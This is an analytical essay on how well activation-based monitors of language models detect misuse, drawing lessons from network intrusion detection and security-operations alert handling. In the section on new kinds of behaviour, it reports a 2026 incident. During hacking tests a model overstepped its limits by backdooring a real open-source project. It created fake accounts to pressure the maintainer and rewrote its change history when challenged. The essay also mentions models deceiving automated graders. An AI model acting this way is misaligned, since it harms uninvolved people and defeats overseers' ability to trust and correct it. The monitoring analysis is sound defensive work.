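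Broad rules like these also match more harmless traffic, and attackers can easily avoid some of them. After examining both problems, Holm gave 8.2 percent as a conservative estimate, or about 15 of the 183 attacks. Most of the 183 probably exploited new flaws by familiar means, so neither figure is much evidence of how well rules catch new kinds of attack. The 54 percent is also lower than one might expect, since rule writers could have known about all 173 older attacks. Evidently they hadn't written working rules for many of them.

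Rules over activations could also catch new kinds of misuse if they use elements that many kinds of misuse need. Posing as a human is useful in many scams, including some new ones. But a rule that required only this element would also fire whenever a user asked the model to play a character.

### Variants of old attacks or new kinds of attack

In their 2010 paper Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding variants of known attacks than at finding wholly new ones. A spam filter, one of machine learning's successes, learns the boundary between spam and legitimate mail from examples of both. An anomaly detector trains only on normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data include every kind of normal activity, and network traffic is too varied for that. A defender who has examples of attacks should therefore use them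 to look for similar attacks.

Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, are more optimistic and say anomaly detection has an "intrinsic ability" to discover new types of attack. One of their examples is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. A detector with a model of normal web requests can flag such an attack without a prior example, because the commands contain unusual characters. The paper also describes espionage campaigns that infect only a few machines and send only occasional, encrypted messages, so the theft of data at the end may be the only step that stands out. The ability therefore depends on a condition that Forrest and colleagues had already stated in 1996, that the attack must do something that normal operation never does.

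Cisco, which develops Snort, built SnortML to catch variants of known attacks. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* (2024) explains that rule writers fit a rule tightly to a known attack to keep false alarms low, so the rule can miss even modest variations. SnortML is a neural network that runs alongside the rules. It was trained on malicious and harmless traffic, such as SQL injections and legitimate database queries, and it computes the probability that a web request contains an attack. A probe does much the same with a language model's activations.

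Despite the title, Cisco describes the targets as "zero-day variants", meaning new variants of attacks on known vulnerabilities. Cisco's test doesn't show how many of these SnortML finds, because Snort already had a hand-written rule for every malicious request in it. The requests came from a commercial traffic generator. The test could show only that SnortML detects what the rules already detect. Cisco expects some attacks to get through and recommends adding tools that work very differently. SnortML's design follows Sommer and Paxson's advice, but that isn't evidence that the advice was right.

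Some of the experiments on activations support them. Chen and colleagues trained probes on unsafe examples and anomaly detectors on safe examples only, and the probes had higher AUROCs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 harmless inputs, the probes would catch between 33 and 58 percent of unsafe inputs, and the better anomaly detector between 3 and 19 percent. The resemblance to Holm's 54 and 17 percent is a coincidence. The test favoured the probes because it contained the kinds of harm they had trained on. They might lose their lead on other kinds, just as the systems in the DARPA evaluation did worse on attacks missing from their training data.

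WeightWatch is the best counterexample, because it flagged most of the replies that hidden backdoors produced without any prior examples of them. It could do this because the difference between the original and the fine-tuned weights shows where any added behaviour must be. Network defenders have no equivalent record of how the next attacker's traffic will differ from normal. Sommer and Paxson's argument seems to hold for detectors that learn only from activations, but it seems weaker where the defender can also examine what changed in the model.

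### New wording

A rule that matches an exact string fails when an attacker changes the string. A probe should be more reliable, because two requests with the same meaning should produce similar activations. However, the probe may have learned a difference other than meaning between its two sets of training examples.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three collections not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains harmless prompts. The table shows the range of results across the seven models.

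| Source of harmful training examples | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 11–31% | 12–43% | 12–21% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 0–8% | 0–15% | 5–11% |

The probes in the second row flagged an average of 3 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 7 percent of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Lowering the threshold would not have fixed them, because they already flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. A larger model didn't help either, as the probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model detected less than those on the 8-billion-parameter one.

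The grammar of the examples is a likely cause. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, while the harmful training examples are mostly questions. A probe could get nearly everything right in training by detecting questions. It would classify most HarmBench and AdvBench requests as harmless, since they are instructions.

In further experiments, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in a request but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17 percent. Single words also affected the probes. They flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

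The results on familiar data showed none of this. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was also more than 95 percent accurate on most of those data sets, so near-perfect accuracy there doesn't show that a probe uses anything beyond vocabulary. Changing the layer or replacing the classifier with a small neural network made little difference.

When asked whether prompts from the same collections were harmful, three of the models answered with at least 96.5 percent accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use this understanding. But a model may work out whether a request is harmful mainly when someone asks, which would leave less for a probe to find the rest of the time.

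The training sets were also very narrow, with one source of harmful examples, one source of harmless ones, and at most 500 examples from each. A probe trained on a dozen sources, with questions and instructions among both the harmful and the harmless examples, might do much better. The results are a good reason to distrust a probe that has only passed a test on data like its training data, but they don't show that all probes rely on surface patterns.

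GAVEL coped much better with new wording. Its example texts are in English, and Rozenfeld and colleagues tested four of its rules on dialogues in two other languages:

| Misuse | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Phishing | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Delusion | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Tax authority scam | 86% | 97% | 98% |

False alarm rates were at most 2 percent. A detector that had learned only English trigger words would have failed in Mandarin, so GAVEL's detectors must respond to something more abstract. One reason may be that each element's positive and negative examples all come from GPT-4.1, so their styles are similar and a detector can't separate them by style alone. Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, could distinguish one collection from another by its grammar.

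The dialogues describe the same scams and abuses in every language, so these rates only measure detection of new wording. GPT-4.1 also wrote the original test dialogues, so they are probably more similar to the training texts than real conversations would be. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran a harder test using three outside collections and an automated tool for writing rules. An operator describes the misuse, language models propose the rules, identify missing elements and write example texts for them, and another model checks the results. The rules detected 97 percent of the political risk cases and 91 and 98 percent of two kinds of hate speech, but only 76 percent of requests for phishing guidance. These figures come without false alarm rates, which are needed to judge them because a rule that fired on everything would detect 100 percent of cases.

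New wording mainly causes false alarms in an anomaly detector. The detector may well flag a scam in a language missing from its trusted data, but it is likely to flag a recipe in that language too. The detector that flagged almost all harmless Swahili inputs would probably also have flagged almost every Swahili scam, so its alerts would not have helped the operator tell the two apart. Labelled examples are therefore the better basis for catching attacks in new wording, provided they are varied enough.

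### New combinations

GAVEL's 23 elements form 253 pairs, but only nine of them are enough to trigger any of its nine rules. Suppose a user asks for a letter threatening a shopkeeper with a fire unless they send cryptocurrency. The detectors should recognise four elements: creating content, threatening, telling someone to send something, and payment tools. No rule matches this combination, so GAVEL would raise no alarm even though it had detected every part of the extortion. An engineer could fix this in a minute by adding the rule "threaten AND payment tools", and could run it on old conversations, but would first have to think of the combination or see a case of it.

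The detectors seem able to handle unfamiliar combinations of elements, since they often recognise several at once after training on one at a time. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried GAVEL on deceptive marketing, in which a model works self-promotion into medical advice. A rule that combines building trust with the topic of healthcare detected 73 percent of the cases, compared with 24 percent for GPT-4 reading the text. This is good evidence that existing elements can serve a new purpose, but someone had already identified the problem and chosen the rule. Read literally, the rule also covers a reassuring answer from an honest medical assistant.

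An anomaly detector doesn't need anyone to name the combination, but the usual distance score gives it surprisingly little weight. Take two properties that each move the activations by two standard deviations, along different directions. If the correlation between the directions is $\rho$, together they contribute

$$\frac{2^2 - 2\rho\,(2)(2) + 2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the properties are independent in the trusted data, then $\rho = 0$ and the contribution is 8, exactly the sum of what each would contribute alone. The combination adds nothing, even if the two have never occurred together before. If they tend to exclude each other, with $\rho = -0.5$, the contribution is 16. Even that would disappear in the earlier example with 4,096 independent directions, where the squared distance of normal cases has a standard deviation of about 90.

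Counting new sparse autoencoder features doesn't help to find new combinations, since every feature in a combination may be familiar. A score that compares an input with its nearest neighbours can do better if the combination falls in a gap between clusters. On present evidence, neither signature rules nor anomaly detection finds new combinations reliably, but an engineer can add a rule as soon as somebody notices the problem.

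### A new kind of behaviour

A rule can catch a new kind of behaviour if that behaviour contains a familiar element, such as the no-operation instructions in Holm's test. A rule can also catch new behaviour by specifying what is allowed and rejecting everything else, as with the CAST health assistant, which refused everything unrelated to health. This approach suits an assistant with one job, but a general-purpose model has no short list of permitted subjects, and an agent can misbehave while working on a permitted subject.

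An incident in July 2026 shows how hard such cases are. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of advanced models when some of them took unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), and the model rewrote the record of its code changes when challenged. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused it, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The legal news site Out-Law quotes AISI as saying that it had not encountered deception of this severity before.

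How an activation monitor would have performed is a matter of conjecture, but it is possible to say what each kind would have needed. The tactic itself was old. In 2024 a backdoor got into XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, after apparently fake accounts had pressed its maintainer to share control of the project. An engineer who remembered that case could have written the rule

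"writes malicious code AND poses as a human AND builds trust"

before July, and GAVEL already has the last two elements. What was new was that a model did this unasked, to a real person.

This is also why the rule would have worked poorly. In a test of hacking abilities, the testers want the model to write malicious code and may also want it to use false identities. To separate the incident from permitted work, the rule would need another element, such as the target being a real person outside the test. Nobody knows whether the model represented this in a form that a probe could detect. Asking the model would not settle this, because a model that answers a direct question correctly may not represent the same judgement in its activations while doing something else.

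Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record, a news site, reports that this model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), account compromise or evasion of security measures. The summary then resumed. This suggests that the reasoning contained recognisable elements of known misuse, and that a monitor looking for them might have raised an alert. But plans of this kind are common in hacking tests, so a similar refusal could well occur when nothing has gone wrong.

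Whether the behaviour would have looked unusual internally depends on the trusted data. Compared with ordinary chats, the whole hacking test is unusual, so an anomaly detector would have raised alarms from the start. Compared with earlier hacking tests, writing malicious code is normal and only the dealings with the maintainer could stand out. But those dealings consisted of steps that are routine for a coding model, such as submitting code, answering a reviewer and editing a project's history. The unusual part was the reason for the steps, which is what Christiano wanted a detector to recognise. The methods that come closest to doing so have shown their best results on behaviours that researchers planted, whereas this one presumably developed in training.

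Trusted data may also contain misbehaviour. According to The Record, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented comparable cases in which the targets of the deception were automated graders instead of people. If runs like those were among the trusted examples, the detector would have treated some deception as normal. It also could not have compared many new examples at once, which helped detectors in the quirky-model experiments, because the first case of a new behaviour arrives alone. A model or user that knows about a monitor may adapt to it, so tests without such adaptation probably overstate detection rates.

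The length of the attempt may have helped the defender. Suppose an agent takes one step a minute for 34 hours, or 2,040 steps, and a monitor raises a false alarm on one harmless step in 1,000. A harmless run would produce about two alarms. If 200 of the steps involved deception and the monitor caught only one in 20 of those, the run would produce about twelve alarms, which would stand out. A monitor far too weak to judge a single message could therefore still catch a long deception. This fails if the monitor responds to all the deceptive steps in much the same way, because if it misses the first, it will probably miss the rest.

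## What happens when normal use or the model changes

An anomaly detector can flag a new attack as unusual only while its baseline of normal activity is accurate. Users change what they do and developers change the software, so a baseline may be wrong within two months. Signature rules also go out of date, though often for different reasons.

### Normal traffic is unstable

Sommer and Paxson warned in 2010 that network traffic varies far more than people expect. Even without an attack, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications on a single network can change enormously within hours or even seconds. A detector must accept some of this variation to be useful, but if it accepts all of it, it has little left to flag. There is also no guarantee that the traffic used to train the detector is free of attacks.

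One remedy they proposed is to aggregate traffic over longer periods, because traffic that looks erratic from second to second follows fairly regular daily and weekly patterns. The other is to monitor properties that change little. For example, the set of services an office computer offers to other machines often stays the same for a long time, even though the services it contacts change constantly.

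Even a small change in normal activity can cause many more false alarms, because a useful threshold has to be very strict. In the earlier example, the detector measures 4,096 independent activations and flags 1 in 10,000 normal cases. If users start to write slightly more varied prompts, the standard deviation of every activation might rise by 1 percent. The average squared distance would then rise by nearly one of its own standard deviations, from 4,096 to about 4,178, and the detector would flag about 1 normal case in 390. At a million conversations a day, that means about 2,600 false alarms instead of 100.

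### Misbehaviour in the trusted data

Suppose some misbehaviour shifts the activations by $s$ standard deviations in one direction, and a detector measures only that direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted examples contains the same misbehaviour, those examples move the mean and widen the apparent normal range. A new case of the misbehaviour then has an average score of

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,s}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,s^2}}$$

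For a shift of six standard deviations, the score is 6 with clean data and falls to 5.1 when 1 percent of the examples are bad, 3.5 at 5 percent and 2.6 at 10 percent. A few bad examples therefore do limited damage to a detector that uses averages. This fits the experiments with correlated losses, where accuracy declined only gradually as contamination rose to 5 percent.

Detectors that keep a list of everything seen so far are more fragile. If the training runs include even one attack, its system calls enter the table of normal sequences, and a list of sparse autoencoder features has the same problem. WeightWatch widens a range whenever a conversation falls outside it, so after the first use of a backdoor, an equally strong second use can pass unless someone has investigated the alarm and restored the old range.

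If someone discovers a bad example in the baseline data, an engineer can delete it, recompute the baseline and run the corrected detector over old conversations to check for anything the old one missed. Rechecking is possible only if the operator kept those conversations, which privacy rules may not allow.

### Whether activations are steadier than traffic

Between updates, a model's weights don't change, so the same text keeps producing the same activations. Any drift in the activations must therefore come from the model's inputs, including prompts, documents, tool results and the operator's instructions. In a computer network, the system itself also changes, because people install programs and connect devices all the time.

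The model's inputs are open-ended, however. A chatbot may receive a legal contract, a recipe in Swahili and a million tokens of code within the same minute. Operators usually place hidden instructions before each conversation, and the model uses them when it processes every later token, so adding a paragraph to those instructions could shift the activations of every conversation on the same day.

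The evidence so far suggests that such changes can increase false alarms. GAVEL's false alarm rate was eleven times higher on chats with an AI assistant than on everyday dialogues, with the same rules and model. The distance-based detector also raised false alarms on Swahili, though adding 20 examples removed most of them. Sommer and Paxson's warning therefore seems to apply to activations too. But the problem is easier to fix here than in network intrusion detection, because the operator knows when the model or its instructions changed and can collect new examples within minutes.

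Aggregating alarms helps with a language model too, but it doesn't show which conversations are harmful. If a monitor normally flags 0.8 percent of 40,000 conversations an hour, it raises about 320 alarms, give or take 18. An hour with 450 alarms means that something has changed; perhaps there is a coordinated attack or a new product feature. A language model's weights change less than its other properties, which may be one reason why methods that use them have done well.

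### When every trusted answer is "true"

The quirky-model experiments accidentally show what happens when a baseline no longer fits. The detectors learned from easy questions and then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. In two of the data sets, science questions and city populations, a question's difficulty almost completely predicted its correct answer. Johnston and colleagues report that the correct answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. For city populations, the answers to Alice's questions went from all "true" on the easy questions to all "false" on the hard ones.

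Every correct answer in the test was therefore new to the detector. When Bob's rule of thumb got a hard question wrong, its answer was nearly always "true", which counted as normal for the detector. A detector that responded to the answer itself would have ranked Bob's errors as more normal than Alice's correct answers.

Distances have the same problem. Suppose the change from easy to hard questions moves all activations by ten standard deviations in one direction, which gives Alice's questions a squared distance of about 100. If Bob's rule adds three standard deviations in an unrelated direction, his squared distance is about 109. This difference of 9 is hard to detect because ordinary variation of one standard deviation along the first direction changes the squared distance by about 20. If Bob's rule instead moves the activations three standard deviations back towards the easy questions,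 his squared distance is only 49.

On the science questions, no detector had an AUROC above 0.64 for Mistral or 0.57 for Llama. Llama had never learned to answer these questions differently for Bob, so its result is not very informative. Detectors usually did well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to their spread, but on the science questions they did badly even though the averages were far apart. This suggests that the activations did differ and that the baseline hid the difference. Johnston and colleagues say only that the shift in answers may have contributed.

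The results for city populations complicate the explanation. The shift in answers was just as extreme, yet the best detector scored 0.99 on Mistral and 0.58 on Llama, so a bad baseline doesn't always ruin detection. Whether it does may depend on whether the misbehaviour and the shift affect the same directions, which nobody can check in advance without examples of the misbehaviour.

### Longer prompts and longer conversations

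Probes have no explicit model of normal activity, but their thresholds depend on one. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by putting a harmful request before, after or between entire codebases. They also tested the probes on conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The training data included such conversations, but it included long prompts only in the one case marked in the table.

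| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, using the maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
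| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The plain average failed through dilution, since a request of 200 tokens is only one part in 4,500 of such a prompt. This is the cost of aggregation, which makes the normal range steadier but hides a small event inside a large total. The attention probe had the same problem. (Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness on long prompts as too many false alarms, but in their main results it raised none there and missed most of the attacks.)

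Using the maximum causes the opposite failure: it caught every long attack but flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts. A related probe that was trained with the maximum flagged 8 percent of them, and a version that added up 20 such maxima flagged 82 percent. The ten-token average is a good compromise. A test on short prompts would not have revealed any of these failures, since all the designs performed fairly similarly there.

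Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times more expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. Changing the design was therefore the better solution here. It worked because the engineers knew that prompts would get longer, so the same approach won't work for changes that engineers don't anticipate.

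Multi-turn attacks remained difficult even with examples in the training data. The ten-token probe missed three times as many of these as of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more of them, so the attacks themselves are part of the difficulty. The probe flagged 11.5 percent of harmless conversations about security, and Flash flagged 19.7 percent. The percentages are all multiples of 1/61, which implies that the test set had only 61 conversations and that the probe raised 7 false alarms and Flash 12.

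### What a model update does to each monitor

A new version of a model has different weights, so the same text produces different activations. GAVEL's rules and example texts still apply, but an engineer has to retrain the detector. This requires running about 6,900 texts (about 300 for each of 23 elements) through the new model and recording the activations. If each revised text has 100 tokens, this step takes about six hours at the speed measured for Mistral-7B, and less if the computer processes several texts at once.

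The engineer must then set new thresholds, for which Rozenfeld and colleagues used 50 misuse dialogues per category and 20 checked dialogues per element. The best layers may also be different. This takes a modest amount of work. The same texts worked on four models from different developers, which suggests that the process would usually succeed after an ordinary update. A much larger model would need more computing time but hardly more labour.

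Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't test what happens if an operator keeps the old detector. In the quirky-model experiments, though, Johnston and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the original Llama model and applied them to the fine-tuned one. Detectors that used these features had an average AUROC of up to 0.74, the same as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. This suggests that a small update may leave the meaning of most directions intact, but teaching a model to answer simple questions in two ways is a much smaller change than a new release.

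An anomaly detector needs a new baseline after the model is updated. Saved conversations contain the old model's replies, which the new model might not have written. A realistic baseline therefore needs replies from the new model, and someone has to judge whether they are normal. If the update introduced misbehaviour that nobody has noticed, that misbehaviour becomes part of the baseline. Retraining a rule's detector in GAVEL doesn't raise this problem, because a text that contains a threat still contains one after the update.

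Building the baseline can also take a long time. At a million conversations a day, WeightWatch needs almost a month to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. If the model were updated monthly, WeightWatch would reach that target just before it had to start again. Rerunning saved prompts on the new model would shorten the wait.

### How security centres maintain their rules

Network rules need attention less often than one might think. A study by Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, summarised by NCC Group, followed 130,000 rules for up to 13 years at a company that monitors hundreds of networks. The collections kept growing, and rule writers deleted few rules apart from occasional purges. They changed what a rule detects in only about 23 percent of cases. They made most changes because the threats had changed or a rule raised too many alerts. The company had no fixed schedule for revising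 its own rules, and staff made some revisions when they had nothing else to do.

Such a large collection is manageable because the vast majority of its rules never raised an alert. About 650 rules, or 0.5 percent, raised more than 80 percent of the 62 million alerts. The company's own rules, which it updated more often than the commercial ones, also detected incidents at a higher rate.

Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners from nine organisations for *Alert Alchemy* to find out how people decide which rules to keep. All 17 judged rules by how specific they were and how many alerts they raised. Sixteen mentioned false positives, but only three mentioned missed attacks as a main concern. One company tested new rules on the traffic of several of its largest customers and treated a lack of alerts as a sign of quality. This test screens out noisy rules, but a rule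 that could never fire would also pass.

Rules that companies buy caused the most complaints. One practitioner said that 99 percent of the internet addresses listed in commercial rules were out of date, some by three or four years. One company received a rule that flagged any use of an old file-sharing protocol. Many of its clients still used the protocol legitimately, and the rule produced so many alerts that the company's systems broke. Customers can switch off a commercial rule, but if they edit it, the supplier's next update undoes the change.

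In Vermeer and colleagues' interviews, most of the organisations that tailored their rules to particular networks removed rules for software the client no longer ran. Others kept old rules if the threat was severe enough, partly because checking thousands of rules by hand takes more work than leaving them in place. Most organisations also spent several weeks learning what was normal on a new client's network before monitoring it. The interviews also show that defenders who use signatures still need to know what is normal in order to choose and tune their rules.

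This experience applies only partly to activations. Network rules often become outdated because attackers move to new addresses, whereas a rule about threats and payments doesn't depend on an address. It does depend on a detector, which a model update can disable without anyone noticing. If most rules don't fire in normal use, a broken rule looks the same as a working one. The remedy is to run a fixed set of harmful and harmless conversations through the monitor after every update and check that each rule fires on the harmful ones but not the harmless ones.

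### Letting language models write the rules

GAVEL's automatic tool does much of the writing. The operator first answers a chatbot's questions about the roles of user and assistant, typical behaviour and the limits the model must not cross. Language models then write the rules, example texts and a set of test conversations.

This lets an operator respond quickly to a new kind of misuse, but the rules, the example texts and the test may all omit the same variants of it. The trials on outside collections, with detection rates of 76 to 98 percent, are a better check, but without false alarm rates they don't show whether the rules also flag harmless text.

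Automatic rule writing for computer networks is older. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) describes an early system, Honeycomb, that built Snort rules from text that recurred in attacks on decoy machines. Such rules tended to be narrow. More recent systems use language models. Hex2Sign turns recorded traffic into Suricata rules, and another works from vulnerability reports and existing rules. Hadi and colleagues object that this work relied on small collections of roughly 400 to 700 rules and mostly produced close variants of existing rules.

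Hadi and colleagues assembled more than 150,000 network rules and 50,000 rules for recognising malicious files, with notes on the threat behind each one. Their system drafts a rule from an analyst's request and a sample of the attack's traffic, then refines it and checks its syntax and meaning. They report that the system raised the detection rate for unseen attacks from 45 to 87.4 percent and lowered the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 2.3 percent.

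The system needs a recorded sample of an attack before it can write a rule, so it doesn't provide a way to detect attacks that no one has seen. Its main benefit is to shorten the time between the first sighting of an attack and a working rule. A false alarm rate of 2.3 percent is also far too high for rules that raise alarms directly. If 1 event in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 260 would be real.

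Writing rules is only part of the work. If a few hundred rules out of 130,000 raise most of the alerts, a program that writes thousands more will occasionally add one that raises more alerts than people can investigate. An operator can then add rules only as fast as it can test them on saved conversations, before they affect any user.

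## Whether the people who receive alarms can use and trust them

In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment card records from Target, a large American retailer. Target's security software detected the intrusion and raised alarms, which one team passed to another, but nobody stopped the theft. A detector's error rates don't measure this kind of failure, because it happens after the detector has correctly raised an alarm.

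### The alarms at Target

According to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the attackers entered Target's network on November 12 and had infected most of the cash registers by November 30. That day they installed software to send the stolen data out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on December 2. A FireEye detection system raised an alert at each installation. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. The data began to leave on December 2, so Target had about two days when it could have prevented this by acting on the first FireEye alert. It began to investigate only after the Justice Department warned it on December 12.

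The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary". NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach* reports that a team in Bangalore sent the alerts to headquarters in Minneapolis. Target later said its staff had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. Two outside experts thought the company probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. The Senate committee, which relied on press reports and published analyses, also suggests that staff may have taken the alert for a false positive, which is plausible but a guess.

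FireEye's system could also delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched this off. The two experts said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because a mistaken deletion could halt a company's email and web traffic. Target didn't trust the detector to act alone, so it left the decision to people, who may then have ignored the detector because they didn't trust it either.

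Operators of language models can more often let an alarm trigger action automatically. Anthropic's classifiers can refuse a query without waiting for a person, and a mistaken refusal deprives only one user of one answer. Closing a business customer's account or stopping an agent halfway through a long task is more like deleting files at Target, because a mistake could do more harm, so an operator will probably want a person to look at the alarm first.

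### What analysts dislike about their alarms

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres and interviewed 21, who worked in seven centres, mostly in Britain. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming, and 18 thought a person had to take part in the initial analysis.

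The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. An incident responder at another centre objected to calling all such alarms false, because many are benign triggers. Alahmadi and colleagues adopt this distinction and use "false alarm" only when there was no real security event. One interviewee gave Snort rules that detect outdated versions of Java as an example of benign triggers. The rules were always right, but many companies kept the old versions on purpose, so the centre received a flood of alarms that nobody would act on.

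Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99 percent consists mostly of benign triggers. They based this on the interviewees' impressions and didn't count any alarms. Yang and colleagues' count at the supercomputing centre gives the conclusion some support, since benign triggers were the largest group, at 49 percent.

Many complaints were about rules that were too loose. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale raised an alarm for SQL injection, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks. Others said that, to catch every variant, rule writers made malware signatures so broad that an alarm no longer showed which malware had caused it.

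Analysts also disliked alarms that came without an explanation. Many commercial products keep their detection logic secret and provide only a one-sentence description. The analyst then has to inspect the network traffic, which is impossible if it is encrypted. The incident responder said he couldn't have much respect for a tool if he couldn't see why it fired. He and others thought more highly of alarms that combined evidence from several sources, especially when the centre's own analysts had written the rule.

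From these interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues derive five properties that an alarm should have:

- Reliable: it rests on features that don't change constantly, and the tool's makers measure false alarms and benign triggers separately.
- Explainable: the analyst can understand why the tool raised it and judge whether to believe it.
- Analytical: it supports the analyst's own questions and reasoning.
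- Contextual: it comes with relevant facts about the network and the business, such as working hours. (One centre had investigated a lack of traffic on Fridays before realising that the customer might not work that day.)
- Transferable: the organisation can adapt the tool to its own network.

### Why another study found less concern

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 did not consider false positives a major problem. (The paper's introduction says none of the 18 considered them a major problem, but its results table agrees with the figure of 15.) A more common complaint was that staff couldn't see all the devices on the network they were defending.

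Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because the term "false positive" is vague. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kokulu and colleagues define the term as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, a definition that includes benign triggers. However, the interviewees may have had a narrower meaning in mind.

A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. False positives can be very frequent without being a major problem if staff know how to handle them. All of Kokulu and colleagues' participants tuned their systems by hand to remove false positives, and one manager said his centre was good at it. In Alahmadi's survey, most respondents reported frequent false positives, yet only six of the 20 thought intrusion detection systems were inadequate at detecting attacks.

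The participants in the two studies also worked in different kinds of workplace. Thirteen of the 18 in Kokulu's study worked in centres that defended their own organisation, where staff can more easily find out what is normal and change the rules. Nearly half of those in Alahmadi's study worked for companies that monitor other organisations' networks. Analysts there depend on what the customer tells them, and some said they passed on doubtful alarms for fear of missing something.

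Another manager, however, told Kokulu and colleagues that he could tune out every false positive, but would then miss some real incidents. A centre with few alarms may therefore have tuned its rules well, or tuned them so far that they miss real incidents.

### Judging an alarm and explaining it

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how analysts triage real alarms, meaning how they decide which ones deserve further work. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts at one European security operations centre (SOC) six cases from the centre's own records. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether the alarm in each case was true or false and write down why.

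| Case | Alarm | Judged correctly, of 12 | Also explained correctly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own security scanner | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, allowed by a special firewall rule | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions from an unstable wireless connection | False | 9 | 3 |
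| Malicious script that the antivirus software had isolated | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases (83 percent) correctly. They also gave a correct explanation in 22 of those 60, according to the paper's summary, though the results by case add up to 23. Some explanations just repeated the name of the alarm, such as "Suspected Botnet".

Someone who called every alarm false would have scored 67 percent, so the analysts' 83 percent is less impressive than it looks. The main text counts the Windows case as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true one because the machine involved should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy was only 75 percent. The disagreement also shows that the correct answer can be hard to establish, even with the centre's records and plenty of time.

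Moosmann and colleagues infer that the analysts relied more on intuition than on explicit reasoning. But some analysts may have known the reason and expressed it badly, since they had about five minutes per case, which most said was too little, and couldn't consult colleagues as they normally would. Because the study involved 12 people from one centre, the exact percentages matter less than the gap between judging and explaining, which appeared in all six cases and was widest for the developers' traffic.

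Experienced or confident participants did not always give good explanations. The best performers compared several fields in the logs, checked the database of the company's machines, and looked for related events. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was available, and they had trouble finding it in time. An alarm that included the machine's role and owner might have helped them more than a more accurate detector.

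A correct judgement may be enough to close a single alarm, even without a correct reason. But without the reason, the judgement is less useful to a colleague who takes over the case, and it doesn't show an engineer how to change the rule. An AI company that closes someone's account also can't answer an appeal well by saying only that the activity looked suspicious.

### What practitioners think of learned detectors

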